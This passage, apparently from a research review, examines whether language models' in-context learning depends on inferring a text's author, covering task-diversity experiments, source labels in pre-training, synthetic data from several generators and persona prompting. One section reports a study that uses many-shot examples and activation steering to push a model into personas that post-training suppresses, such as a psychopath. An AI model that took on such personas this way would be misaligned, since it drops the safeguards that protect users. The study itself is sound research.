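Here, Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The other ideal predictor is ridge regression, which has a prior over every possible w. Suppose there is only one weight, and training included only the values 1 and 3. As a prompt supplies more examples generated with a weight of 2.4, the memorising predictor's estimate approaches 3, while ridge regression's approaches 2.4.

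Every network in the main comparison trained on 128 million sequences. Those that saw up to about 64 different tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. Networks trained on more tasks behaved less like it, and those trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, because further training on the same tasks moved networks below it towards memorising and networks above it towards ridge regression. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Increasing the weights per task from eight to 32 raised the threshold only about fourfold, although the range of possible tasks grew exponentially.

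A prior over only the tasks seen in training does not explain this result. Above the threshold, a network gives weight to tasks that never occurred in training, which makes its loss on the training tasks higher than necessary. An ideal learner given the list of training tasks would exclude all others. The network also outperformed a version of the memorising predictor that blurred each task by the best possible amount, which suggests that it had not simply stored the tasks imprecisely.

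Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it doesn't follow Bayes' rule with the training tasks as the prior, though ridge regression does follow it with a wider prior. When the tasks came from a differently shaped distribution, the networks learned the predictor suited to that shape instead. They had generalised from a sample of tasks to the distribution behind it. A model that did the same with authors would have a prior over combinations of traits that no contributor had, as janus thought it must.

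The experiment tests something like the capability claim on a small scale, since it varied the number of sources and kept the amount of data constant. However, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones, so it doesn't show whether the result extends to unrelated tasks. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide a corpus of text into tasks and count them, so we can't tell whether real corpora are above such a threshold. The result may explain why the transformer trained by Xie and colleagues failed on new concepts, since five concepts are probably far too few to learn what a sixth might be like.

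### Role prompts, pronouns and other context

Lists of examples are a narrow case, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They count any use of context that lowers the loss, as long as the model has learned it from a range of sequences. Formally, a kind of sequence calls for in-context learning if

E[L(best prediction from o₁, …, oₜ)] < E[L(best prediction from oₜ and t alone)]

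where L is the loss and oₜ is the observation at position t.

By this definition, inferring the author is one kind of in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues cite a prompt that introduced a translation as the work of a masterful French translator and produced better translations than a prompt with a few examples. But their definition also includes making a verb agree with its subject, extending a series of measurements, and working out that "it" means the trophy in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. "It" means the trophy whoever wrote the sentence. A model can therefore learn a great deal from context without learning anything about its source.

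The definition is so broad that even a program that counts short word sequences meets it. Lampinen and colleagues accept this, and stress that a model may learn to use context in one way without generalising to others. They suspect that simple uses of context, such as tracking pronouns, help models develop more complex ones. If so, part of the ability to learn from examples comes from the structure of language, which nearly all authors share.

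### Prompts and steering in one equation

If a prompt provides evidence about a hidden concept, one should be able to predict how many examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on personas that post-training normally suppresses, such as a psychopath and a moral nihilist. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would, then asked whether it would say a further statement. Half of the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so the model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer. In some trials, they also steered the model's activations towards or away from the persona. Their equation for the logarithm of the odds in favour of the persona is

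log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, m is the strength of steering, and b represents the model's initial belief. The constant a describes how strongly the model responds to steering, while γ and α describe how strongly it responds to examples. In an invented case where b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the persona becomes the more likely speaker after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers that number to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

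The equation's predictions on data left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples at which each persona took over, with a correlation of 0.97. The curves are smooth and the equation has four adjustable constants, so these figures are a little less impressive than they look. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, considered only two possibilities at a time (the persona or its absence) and used models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In another small model, steering had no clear effect.

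If the examples were independent evidence, each would add the same amount to the log odds and α would be zero. Bigelow and colleagues included α because earlier studies had found that later examples count for less. This decline could be a departure from Bayes' rule, or the examples could be partly redundant, like the second "hymenium" in a hobbyist's note. The researchers interpret steering as a change in the prior, but extra evidence would have the same effect in the equation.

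The equation also worked on a task without a persona. The model had to classify the sentiment of financial news from examples that swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". With enough examples, the model adopted the new meanings. The account therefore seems to cover personas as one kind of hidden concept, without giving speakers a special role.

### Tests of Bayesian updating

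The most direct challenge comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They tested a property that any Bayesian predictor must have if the order of the data carries no information:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin. Its probability of heads should be the same for toss 51 and toss 75, because it has the same information about both. If the model generates tosses 51 to 74 itself and then predicts toss 75, its average prediction over many runs should equal its prediction for toss 51. A different average would mean that the generated tosses had shifted the model's predictions, even though they added no information about the coin.

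Falck and colleagues tried this with Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed much more often when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with simple invented patient records. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as they saw more data.

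Some of this may be accumulated error. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and focused on shorter runs. They also suspect that instruction tuning explains why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on the coins. If so, the results for those two models are weaker evidence about pre-training.

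A more basic reply is that the test assumes a Bayesian would treat the prompt as independent draws from one fixed process, but much web text isn't produced that way. A person who makes up a list of coin tosses may avoid long runs of heads, and a table of measurements may drift. A Bayesian whose prior included such sources could fail the test. Xie and colleagues' theory also has prompt examples that are not independent under the training distribution. Changing the order of four examples changed their network's accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

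This reply protects the Bayesian account but makes it harder to test, because one can explain almost any set of predictions by choosing a suitable prior. The account yields definite predictions only when a researcher specifies the hidden variables and their probabilities in advance, as Raventós and colleagues did. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a test for one task at a time, which starts by estimating the model's internal predictor. Falck and colleagues showed that the models they tested were poor substitutes for a statistician's model of repeated trials, which is important for anyone who wants to simulate missing patients. Their results don't rule out that the models infer what kind of source they are reading.

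### Sources that are not people

Can a network learn to learn from context without any human text? Theorists have long had an ideal version of this in Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction with a prior over computer programs. As *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) explains, the probability of a text x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of s)

where the sum runs over the shortest programs s whose output begins with x, and length is in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. Each new symbol rules out the programs that would have printed something else.

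*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes networks trained on the output of universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. It concludes that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. Nothing these networks learn from context comes from a prior over human beings. But a program is an author in the broad sense, and the prior in the formula is over authors of that kind. So the result counts against the idea that in-context learning requires human authors, though it is consistent with the idea that in-context learning consists of inferring a source.

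Artificial data can also help with human text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which models with up to 1.3 billion weights trained first on sequences from formal languages and other simple algorithms. When these sequences made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data, the models did significantly better on natural language, code and informal mathematics than models trained without them. The sequences contain no facts about the world, beliefs or personal style, so the benefit must come from something more abstract, such as practice at tracking patterns. The models still got nearly all their training from ordinary data, and doing better on text doesn't necessarily mean learning better from prompts. But the experiments show that some of a model's preparation for learning from human writing can come from sources that are nothing like human writers.

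### What is left for authors

Variety in the sources of the data explains in-context learning better than authorship does. The networks in these experiments needed many concepts, characters or regression tasks, but they didn't need a person behind the data. Authors are one cause of such variety in a human corpus, because people write about different problems and solve them differently, but the number of authors isn't a reliable measure of it.

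Once a model has recognised a task, what it infers about the author may still affect how well it does the task. Suppose a prompt gives five English phrases with French translations, two of which are wrong. A model that inferred only the task would translate the next phrase correctly, while one that also inferred a careless translator would make a mistake about two times in five. Lampinen and colleagues mention experiments in which models answered accurately even though the answers in the examples were random. Those models had apparently recognised the task and were little affected by its unreliable source. The prompt about the masterful translator, however, added information about the author and improved the result. Similarly, in Karvonen's chess experiments, the network's estimate of the player's skill affected how much of its existing ability it used.

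A broad prior over authors could therefore improve capability in two ways, by supplying more kinds of task to learn from and by letting a prompt elicit better performance. Experiments on regression tasks and handwritten characters can't show how large either effect is in a language model. Measuring the effects would require experiments that change who wrote the training text, or label its sources, while keeping the subjects and tasks as similar as possible.

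## Does changing the sources in the training data change capability?

The best way to test whether breadth over authors causes general capability is to change who wrote the training text and measure the effect on the model. Adding authors to a corpus is not enough, because new authors usually also bring new subjects, facts and kinds of task, which could themselves affect capability.

### The ideal experiment

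Suppose researchers commission two corpora of a billion tokens each. 100 people write 10 million tokens each for the first, and 100,000 people write 10,000 tokens each for the second. Everyone covers the same subjects from the same reference books, and independent judges find the two corpora equally clear and accurate. The researchers train identical networks on each corpus, repeating every run to see how much the results vary by chance. They compare the networks on text by new writers and on tasks unrelated to the subjects in the corpora.

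If the networks trained on more authors also did better on the unrelated tasks, that would be good evidence that a broader prior drives general capability. They might instead be better only at predicting new writers, in which case the broader prior would have no wider benefit. A third corpus, written by 100,000 people of the same age, profession and home town, would separate the effect of the number of authors from the effect of their variety.

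The shared reference books are there because authors differ in what they know as well as how they write. Experiments with simulated experts show that a model can gain from pooling people's knowledge, and it may not need a prior over authors to do this.

No well-known experiment changes only the number of authors in the training data. The closest ones change something else too. A single author can supply only a small training set, since writing 10 million tokens at 1,000 words a day would take about 20 years. Stropkay and colleagues trained eight small networks, each on 643,041 tokens by a different novelist. They could train a ninth on about 80,000 tokens from each of the eight novelists, then compare all nine networks on a novelist whose work was in none of the training sets. Because the networks are so small, this would still provide little evidence about general capability.

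### News from one continent or four

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained networks on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. Some networks trained on articles from one continent and others on a mixture from all four, but each trained on 41.9 billion tokens. The one-continent networks were best at predicting news from their own continent, while a four-continent network was better on a test set drawn equally from all four. Leaving one continent out of the mixture raised the loss on that continent's news and on the combined test set.

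So breadth slightly worsened prediction of familiar text and improved prediction of other text. But continents differ in their institutions, sports and events as well as their journalists, so the benefit may come entirely from subject matter. The amount of distinct text probably differed too. The corpus had about 4 million African articles, which would have to average over 10,000 tokens each to fill the budget without repetition. News articles are much shorter, so the African network must have trained on the same ones several times. These comparisons measured only prediction of news, not performance on unrelated tasks.

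### Telling the model where a document came from

Another approach keeps the same authors in the training data but labels each document's source. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the effect of labels with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a model has to average the two sources' predictions, weighted by its posterior over sources. With labels, it no longer has to infer the source. In the mushroom example, labeling the note as written by a specialist would raise the initial probability of "hymenium" from 0.19% to 1%. The model could then predict the word well without learning that it indicates a specialist. Labels should therefore make it easier for a model to learn what each source's text is like, but give it less practice at inferring the source.

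In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues placed each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left out the domain names for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without domain names. The model trained without them needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding domain names reduced the data needed by a third.

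A gain of one point is small. With 1,000 questions per test, each model's average has a standard error of about half a point, though the comparison is somewhat more precise because both models answered the same questions. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run per experiment, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three corpora, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Changes on individual tests ranged from a gain of 5.2 points on one about elementary science to a loss of 1.6 on one about social situations.

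The labelled model was no better at predicting text on average. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the model trained without labels on the same amount of data.

To find out what information the labels supplied, the researchers tried several kinds.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Last part of the domain name, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| Domain name, for only the most common 0.2% of sites | 56.4% |
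| Domain name | 56.7% |
| Random string that replaces the domain name | 56.7% |
| Topic in two or three words, written by another model | 56.6% |

The random strings worked as well as real names, so the model only needed to know which documents came from the same source. This fits the idea that models learn a profile of each source. But topic labels worked about as well, so grouping by subject may have the same effect as grouping by source. A domain is also a poor stand-in for an author, because a personal blog usually has one author and Wikipedia has a great many.

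Gao and colleagues suggest that labels may work by helping a model learn more from the most useful sources, or by helping it organise what it learns from all of them.

### When labels help and when they harm

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction about lost practice in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars, each made by choosing one of two rule sets at each of five levels. In different versions of the training data, labels identified the rule set used at none, one, three or all five levels. Half the sentences in each labelled version had no labels. They then gave each network the start of a new, unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

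| Levels labelled in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens given | 25 tokens given | 50 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The networks trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when given only five tokens. Probes of their activations identified the rules no better than chance at that point, but worked nearly as well as on the unlabelled network after 50 to 100 tokens. So labels seem to weaken a network's ability to infer the source from little evidence. All the networks had about the same average loss on unlabelled sentences, perhaps because training with labels affected only the first few tokens of each sentence.

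Experiments on real web text show a similar but much smaller effect. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. When test prompts included five worked examples, a model trained with full web addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for one trained without them, and it needed only 60 billion tokens to match the other model's final score. Without the examples, the two scored almost the same (46.9% and 46.7%). Gao and colleagues' main scores also come from prompts with five examples. A long prompt gives a model more evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, so both results fit Higuchi and colleagues' account.

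However, Fan and colleagues found no gain over ordinary training when they followed Gao and colleagues' method, which puts all the unlabelled text at the end of training. Their own successful version mixed unlabelled documents in throughout. They suggest that differences in the data, models and test software may explain why their result differed from Gao and colleagues'.

Labels for quality or for broad categories of topic and format didn't speed up training either, and adding them to the web addresses cancelled the benefit of the addresses. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels speed up training, which could partly explain why short topic descriptions helped in one study and the 576 broad categories didn't in the other. This finding also weakly supports the idea that a finely divided prior is useful, although the divisions can be topics rather than authors or speakers.

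At least one developer has adopted the practice. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes putting each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text, and cites the earlier research as the motivation.

These experiments can only measure the value of information the model could not get from the text itself. If a model can recognise the source after two sentences, a label helps it only until then. Labels could therefore produce only a small gain even if source inference is very important during ordinary training.

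Source labels in the prompt can also affect how much of a trained model's ability appears in its answers. Gao and colleagues' labelled model scored 54.7% on questions about everyday knowledge, asked without examples. Putting the address of a trivia website before the question raised the score to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The weights stayed the same and only the apparent source changed, as with Karvonen's skill vector in chess.

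Labels also cannot make up for missing sources. Mukherjee and colleagues labelled articles with their web address, country and continent, then tested models on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. When the prompt named the country, a 3-billion-weight model trained on labelled articles shifted towards the right answer for both countries in a pair 24.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% for one trained without labels. But when the researchers left a continent out of the training data, models predicted its news less well, with or without labels.

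### Learning more from useful sources

A model's inferences about sources could affect what it learns as well as what it writes. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge they stored per weight. In one experiment, only an eighth of the training text was useful, with each fact appearing 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored by a factor of up to 20. When a special token marked every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of two, and it disappeared when each fact appeared 300 times instead of 100.

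The network evidently learned from training alone that facts after the token were worth storing because they would come up again. The useful and useless biographies came from the same kind of generator, so their writing differed only in the names. In a real corpus, style may provide some of the information that the token provided here. If so, inferring the author could contribute to capability by making training on a mixed corpus more efficient. It would not make the additional authors themselves useful, since in this experiment the network would have done better without the useless biographies.

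The amount of harm also depends on what the other text contains. When the other seven-eighths repeated facts about just 1,000 people, the network learned the useful facts as fast as it did without that text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that learning from a small, knowledge-rich part of a mixture does not always improve smoothly, so results at one model size or proportion may not hold at another.

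*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model learns from it later. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings. They then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions, such as a statement that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

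The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, using both tags but no questions. The model answered questions about the new strings more accurately if the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions with different strings and tags. It was larger when the tags indicated reliability more accurately, and first became noticeable in models with a billion weights.

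This is direct evidence that a source's record can change how much a model learns from new text. But on direct questions about who a string stood for, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that had the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The experiment also used two explicitly marked sources during fine-tuning, so it does not establish that a model does the same in pre-training, where it must recognise millions of authors from their prose.

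### One generator or several

Language models can write far more text than people can, so researchers can vary the number of models that write the training data where they could not vary the number of human authors. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, took about 15,000 questions and tasks with human-written responses, had either one model or four different models write new responses, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the results. Both versions used the same questions, so this study is one of the closest to the ideal experiment.

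Fine-tuning Llama on text from four generators improved its predictions of unseen human responses, while fine-tuning it on text from one made them worse or left them about the same. This supports the view that more varied sources broaden what a model can predict. However, the single generator was the same Llama model being fine-tuned, so the four-generator data had both more sources and less of the model's own writing. Separating these effects would also require fine-tuning Llama on text from each of the other generators alone.

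Models fine-tuned on responses from four generators also gave much more predictable responses than models fine-tuned on responses from thousands of people. The researchers measured predictability as perplexity under the original 8-billion-weight Llama. The average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one generator, 1.38 after training on four, and 2.68 after training on people's responses. The people also used a wider vocabulary than any of the generators. These results don't measure general capability, but Schaffelder and Gatt cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found that more diverse synthetic data improved small models' benchmark scores.

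*BeyondWeb* (2025) compared generators from several model families that rephrased text for pre-training. Each corpus combined 10 billion tokens from one generator with 10 billion tokens of web text, and the benefit was similar whichever family the generator came from. Rephrasing in several styles kept improving the model after the benefit of a single style had levelled off, so variety in presentation may matter more than the choice of generator. However, the experiment did not test several generators together, and half of each corpus was ordinary web text by many people.

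### Personas as artificial authors

Training data can also come from a single model asked to write as many different people. In 2024, Ge and colleagues at Tencent created Persona Hub, which *Polypersona* (2025) describes as a collection of a billion personas drawn from web data. A developer can ask a model for a mathematics problem that a chemist might pose, then for one that a bus driver might pose, and use the results as training data.

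If such data improved a model, variety of authors would be only one possible reason. A persona changes the subject as well as the supposed author, since the chemist's problem will probably be about concentrations and the bus driver's about timetables. Isolating the effect of authors would require comparing the problems with an equally large set that covered the same subjects without personas.

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, examined how much variety personas add. Two sets of instructions made with personas from this collection were less varied on all five measures than two sets written by people. The researchers then gave models 100 creative writing tasks and 100 personas, changing the supposed author while keeping the task the same. Each persona had a detailed form, such as a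 public relations manager who knows about press releases for influencers, and a short form, such as "a PR manager".

One of the study's measures is the compression ratio, or how far a compression program can shrink the text. A lower ratio indicates less repetition. For DeepSeek-V3, with a limit on length, the ratio was 2.29 without a persona, 2.24 with a short one and 2.20 with a detailed one. Personas helped a little, and the extra detail hardly mattered. The study mostly measured wording and did not train a model on the results, so less obvious differences in the text might still be beneficial. But it suggests that one model given a billion persona descriptions would not write text as varied as that of a billion authors.

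Measures of diversity can predict downstream scores even when the author never changes. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes sets of school mathematics problems that GPT-4.1 wrote by varying different numbers of original problems, in the extreme case just one. Across these sets, diversity correlated with the scores of a small model fine-tuned on them. Because GPT-4.1 wrote every set, variety of authors could not have contributed to the correlation.

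| Comparison | Sources | Topics | Quality | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continent or four (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Journalists from different regions | Vary with region | Not equalised | Equal tokens, unequal repetition |
| One generator or four (Schaffelder and Gatt) | One or four models | Same questions | Varies with generator | Same questions, different lengths |
| Different rephrasing models (*BeyondWeb*) | One model per corpus | Same rephrasing instructions | Varies with generator | Equal tokens |
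| Detailed or short personas (Kambhatla and colleagues) | One model playing 100 roles | Same tasks | Not measured | Same number of responses |
| Few or many original problems (*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*) | One model | Varied on purpose | Same generator | Similar number of problems |

### Models that learn mostly from other models

Microsoft's Phi series is the best-known challenge to the idea that a capable model needs text by very many authors. These small models trained heavily on textbook-style passages and exercises generated by larger models, and they did well for their size on standard tests. But the generated text was meant to be clear and instructive, so it differed from ordinary web text in quality and subject as well as in the number of authors. The training data also included selected human text.

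Two small models, Baguettotron and Monad, may be a purer case. According to a post by Kellogg (2025), also titled *Physics of Language Models*, their pre-training data consisted only of Wikipedia's most important articles, which language models had rephrased many times. Such data would have a very narrow range of styles, though Wikipedia covers a wide range of subjects.

Rephrasing can help even though it adds no knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li report that networks trained on only one biography of each person could memorise it word for word yet answer almost no questions about it. Having Llama 2 rewrite each biography 40 times hardly reduced how much knowledge a network could store. Human authors supply this variety naturally, because they describe the same fact in different words. It may be one of the main benefits of having many authors, but a single generator can provide it too, and a model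 can benefit without inferring who is writing.

Still, the generators had themselves been trained on text by many human authors. A student model trained on their output may inherit some of the results of that breadth, such as good explanations and useful combinations of facts. Its success would then show that a model doesn't need to be trained directly on many authors, but not that it could have become capable if no model in the chain had been.

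The same problem affects fine-tuning on one writer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) covers models fine-tuned separately on the work of 30 authors, using 0.89 million to 10.9 million tokens per author. The amount of text had no detectable effect on how often readers preferred the model's writing. We would expect this if a pretrained model needed only enough text to identify a style it could already approximate, but the study had no comparison model trained from scratch on one author.

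A better test would be to compare a student model with a similar model trained on human text, measuring how well each predicts rare kinds of human writers and how well each does on unrelated tasks. If the student did as well on the tasks but predicted those writers much worse, breadth in its own prior would not explain its capability.

### Small and child-directed corpora

Children learn to speak mainly from a few relatives, carers and friends, and they hear far fewer words than a large language model processes. In the BabyLM challenge, a research competition, entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words to test how much a model can learn from a similarly small amount of language. Researchers also train models on child-directed speech, the language that adults use with young children.

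Child-directed speech differs from books and websites in nearly everything the ideal experiment would hold constant. Its sentences are short and repetitive, it is mostly about what is happening in the room, and it leaves out most of what benchmarks test. If a model trained on it did badly at general knowledge, the number of speakers would be one of the least likely reasons. A large collection of transcripts from different families could even have more speakers than a small collection of novels has authors.

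The choice of test can also affect the comparison. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) evaluates small models on several measures, including how well their predictions match human reading times and whether they can keep track of objects as a text describes changes to them. The longer object-tracking prompts ran to 200 or 250 tokens, so the usual 128-token limit cut off their beginnings. The researchers repeated the test with a 256-token limit to check that the missing text had not caused the apparent differences between corpora.

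Children can learn grammar from a few speakers, which suggests that grammar, at least, doesn't depend on a broad prior over authors. But children also see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, so a model might need more varied text to learn the same things.

A small version of the ideal experiment could be feasible with transcripts of family conversation, because they normally identify each speaker. Researchers could train one model on transcripts from 5 families and another on the same number of words from 500, all recorded during meals with children of the same age. They could then test whether the additional families improved the model's grammar and object tracking, or only its predictions of how new families talk.

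## Does taking on a persona, or several, make a model more capable?

If a model's estimate of who is writing limits how much ability it shows, asking it to write as a better author should improve its answers. Karvonen's skill vector improved a chess network's play in a similar way. Chatbot users have tried to get the same effect with prompts. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended starting prompts with "Act as a" followed by a role.

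### Asking for an expert

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) reported encouraging early results in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They gave Vicuna-13B, a small chat model, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and asked which answer it would choose if it were a certain kind of person. It did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one.

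In another test, ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car in the voices of people of different ages, and an image-recognition program matched the descriptions to photographs. The program's matches were correct about 4% of the time with the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% of the time with the 20-year-old's.

A persona can therefore greatly lower a model's score. But the study had no condition without a persona, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out, so these results don't show that a persona can raise the score above its usual level. The neutral comparisons were personas such as "average student", which may have led the model to give mediocre answers.

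Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared prompts using 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, with the question alone. They tested models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions. No role significantly improved accuracy. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered it. Prompts that told the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than prompts that assigned it a role.

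Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy significantly, but methods for predicting that role often did no better than picking one at random. Chance alone could produce the gain from choosing in hindsight. If each change of wording has a 2% chance of correcting a wrong answer, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 162 independent changes will correct it.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found slightly more benefit when they tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Fixed descriptions such as "an expert in math" brought no significant gain on average. The gains came from personas that another model wrote for each question, such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". Such a specific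 description also reveals which concept the question is about, so it may help by giving a hint rather than by making the model write as a better author. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), which covers six models, reports that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a small model correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given the persona of a mathematics expert. Two of the models had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Any persona improved these two models' answers on reasoning, coding and science,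 and an expert in the right field helped no more than a random persona. Hu, Rostami and Thomason attribute this to the longer prompt.

### Why an expert prompt may have little left to do

One simple explanation for these results is that post-training has already selected a competent character, as Marks and colleagues propose, so telling the model that it is an expert adds almost nothing. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time when it writes as a specialist and 50% when it writes as a layperson. If post-training already has it writing as a specialist, an expert prompt would leave its accuracy near 80%.

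| Model and prompt | Probability that the author is a specialist | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 40% | 62% |
| Base model, expert prompt | 95% | 79% |
| Post-trained model, question only | 97% | 79% |
| Post-trained model, expert prompt | 99% | 80% |
| Post-trained model, layperson prompt | 10% | 53% |

The expert prompt raises the base model's score by about 17 points and the post-trained model's by less than one, while the layperson prompt lowers the post-trained model's score by 26. Real results roughly follow this pattern. Giving ChatGPT a child's persona made it much worse at describing cars. Adding the address of a trivia website clearly helped Gao and colleagues' model, which had not been post-trained.

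This explanation still needs a direct test, because none of these studies of expert prompts compared a base model with its post-trained version on the same questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that a model should ideally be competent by default, in which case developers should want a null result. We also can't infer from a null result whether breadth made the model capable, because a prompt changes the posterior over authors but not the weights.

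### What expert prompts change instead

Expert prompts have clearer effects on open-ended writing, but not always for the better. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The average score was 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with the best method of choosing one. That method raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Roles tended to help when the user wanted advice, especially about medicine or psychology, and to hurt when the user wanted a concept explained.

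Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight models, most of them much newer. They cite several earlier evaluations, including Basil and colleagues (2025), as evidence that personas have small and unpredictable effects on benchmark accuracy. Their own tests used tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and ran each task with and without it. The role raised the score for expert depth by 18 to 20 points in four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 points in GPT-5.4, but not at all in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model scored the responses and may have rewarded specialist vocabulary rather than expertise.

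Every model also scored 17 to 30 points lower on following explicit instructions when it was given a role. One task was to write a hospital guideline as a cardiologist without using any commas. Real cardiologists use commas, so imitating them more closely may make this instruction harder to follow. Part of the drop may therefore come from predicting the author too well, though the extra text in the prompt may also have interfered.

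### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

An expert prompt has a model write as a single author, but the model might gain more from several who disagree. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models already work this way. Developers train these models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The researchers propose that this reasoning works partly because it resembles a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise.

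DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models generated reasoning for 8,262 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the reasoning for four behaviours: answering one's own questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1 was more likely than its ordinary counterpart to answer its own questions (by 34.5 percentage points), shift perspective (21.3 points) and reconcile views (19.1 points). The differences for QwQ-32B were larger.

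Gemini also divided each piece of reasoning among speakers and estimated their personalities and fields of expertise. It found five speakers in the reasoning for one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker. The speakers in the reasoning models' text varied more in expertise and in most personality traits than those in the ordinary models' text, but less in conscientiousness.

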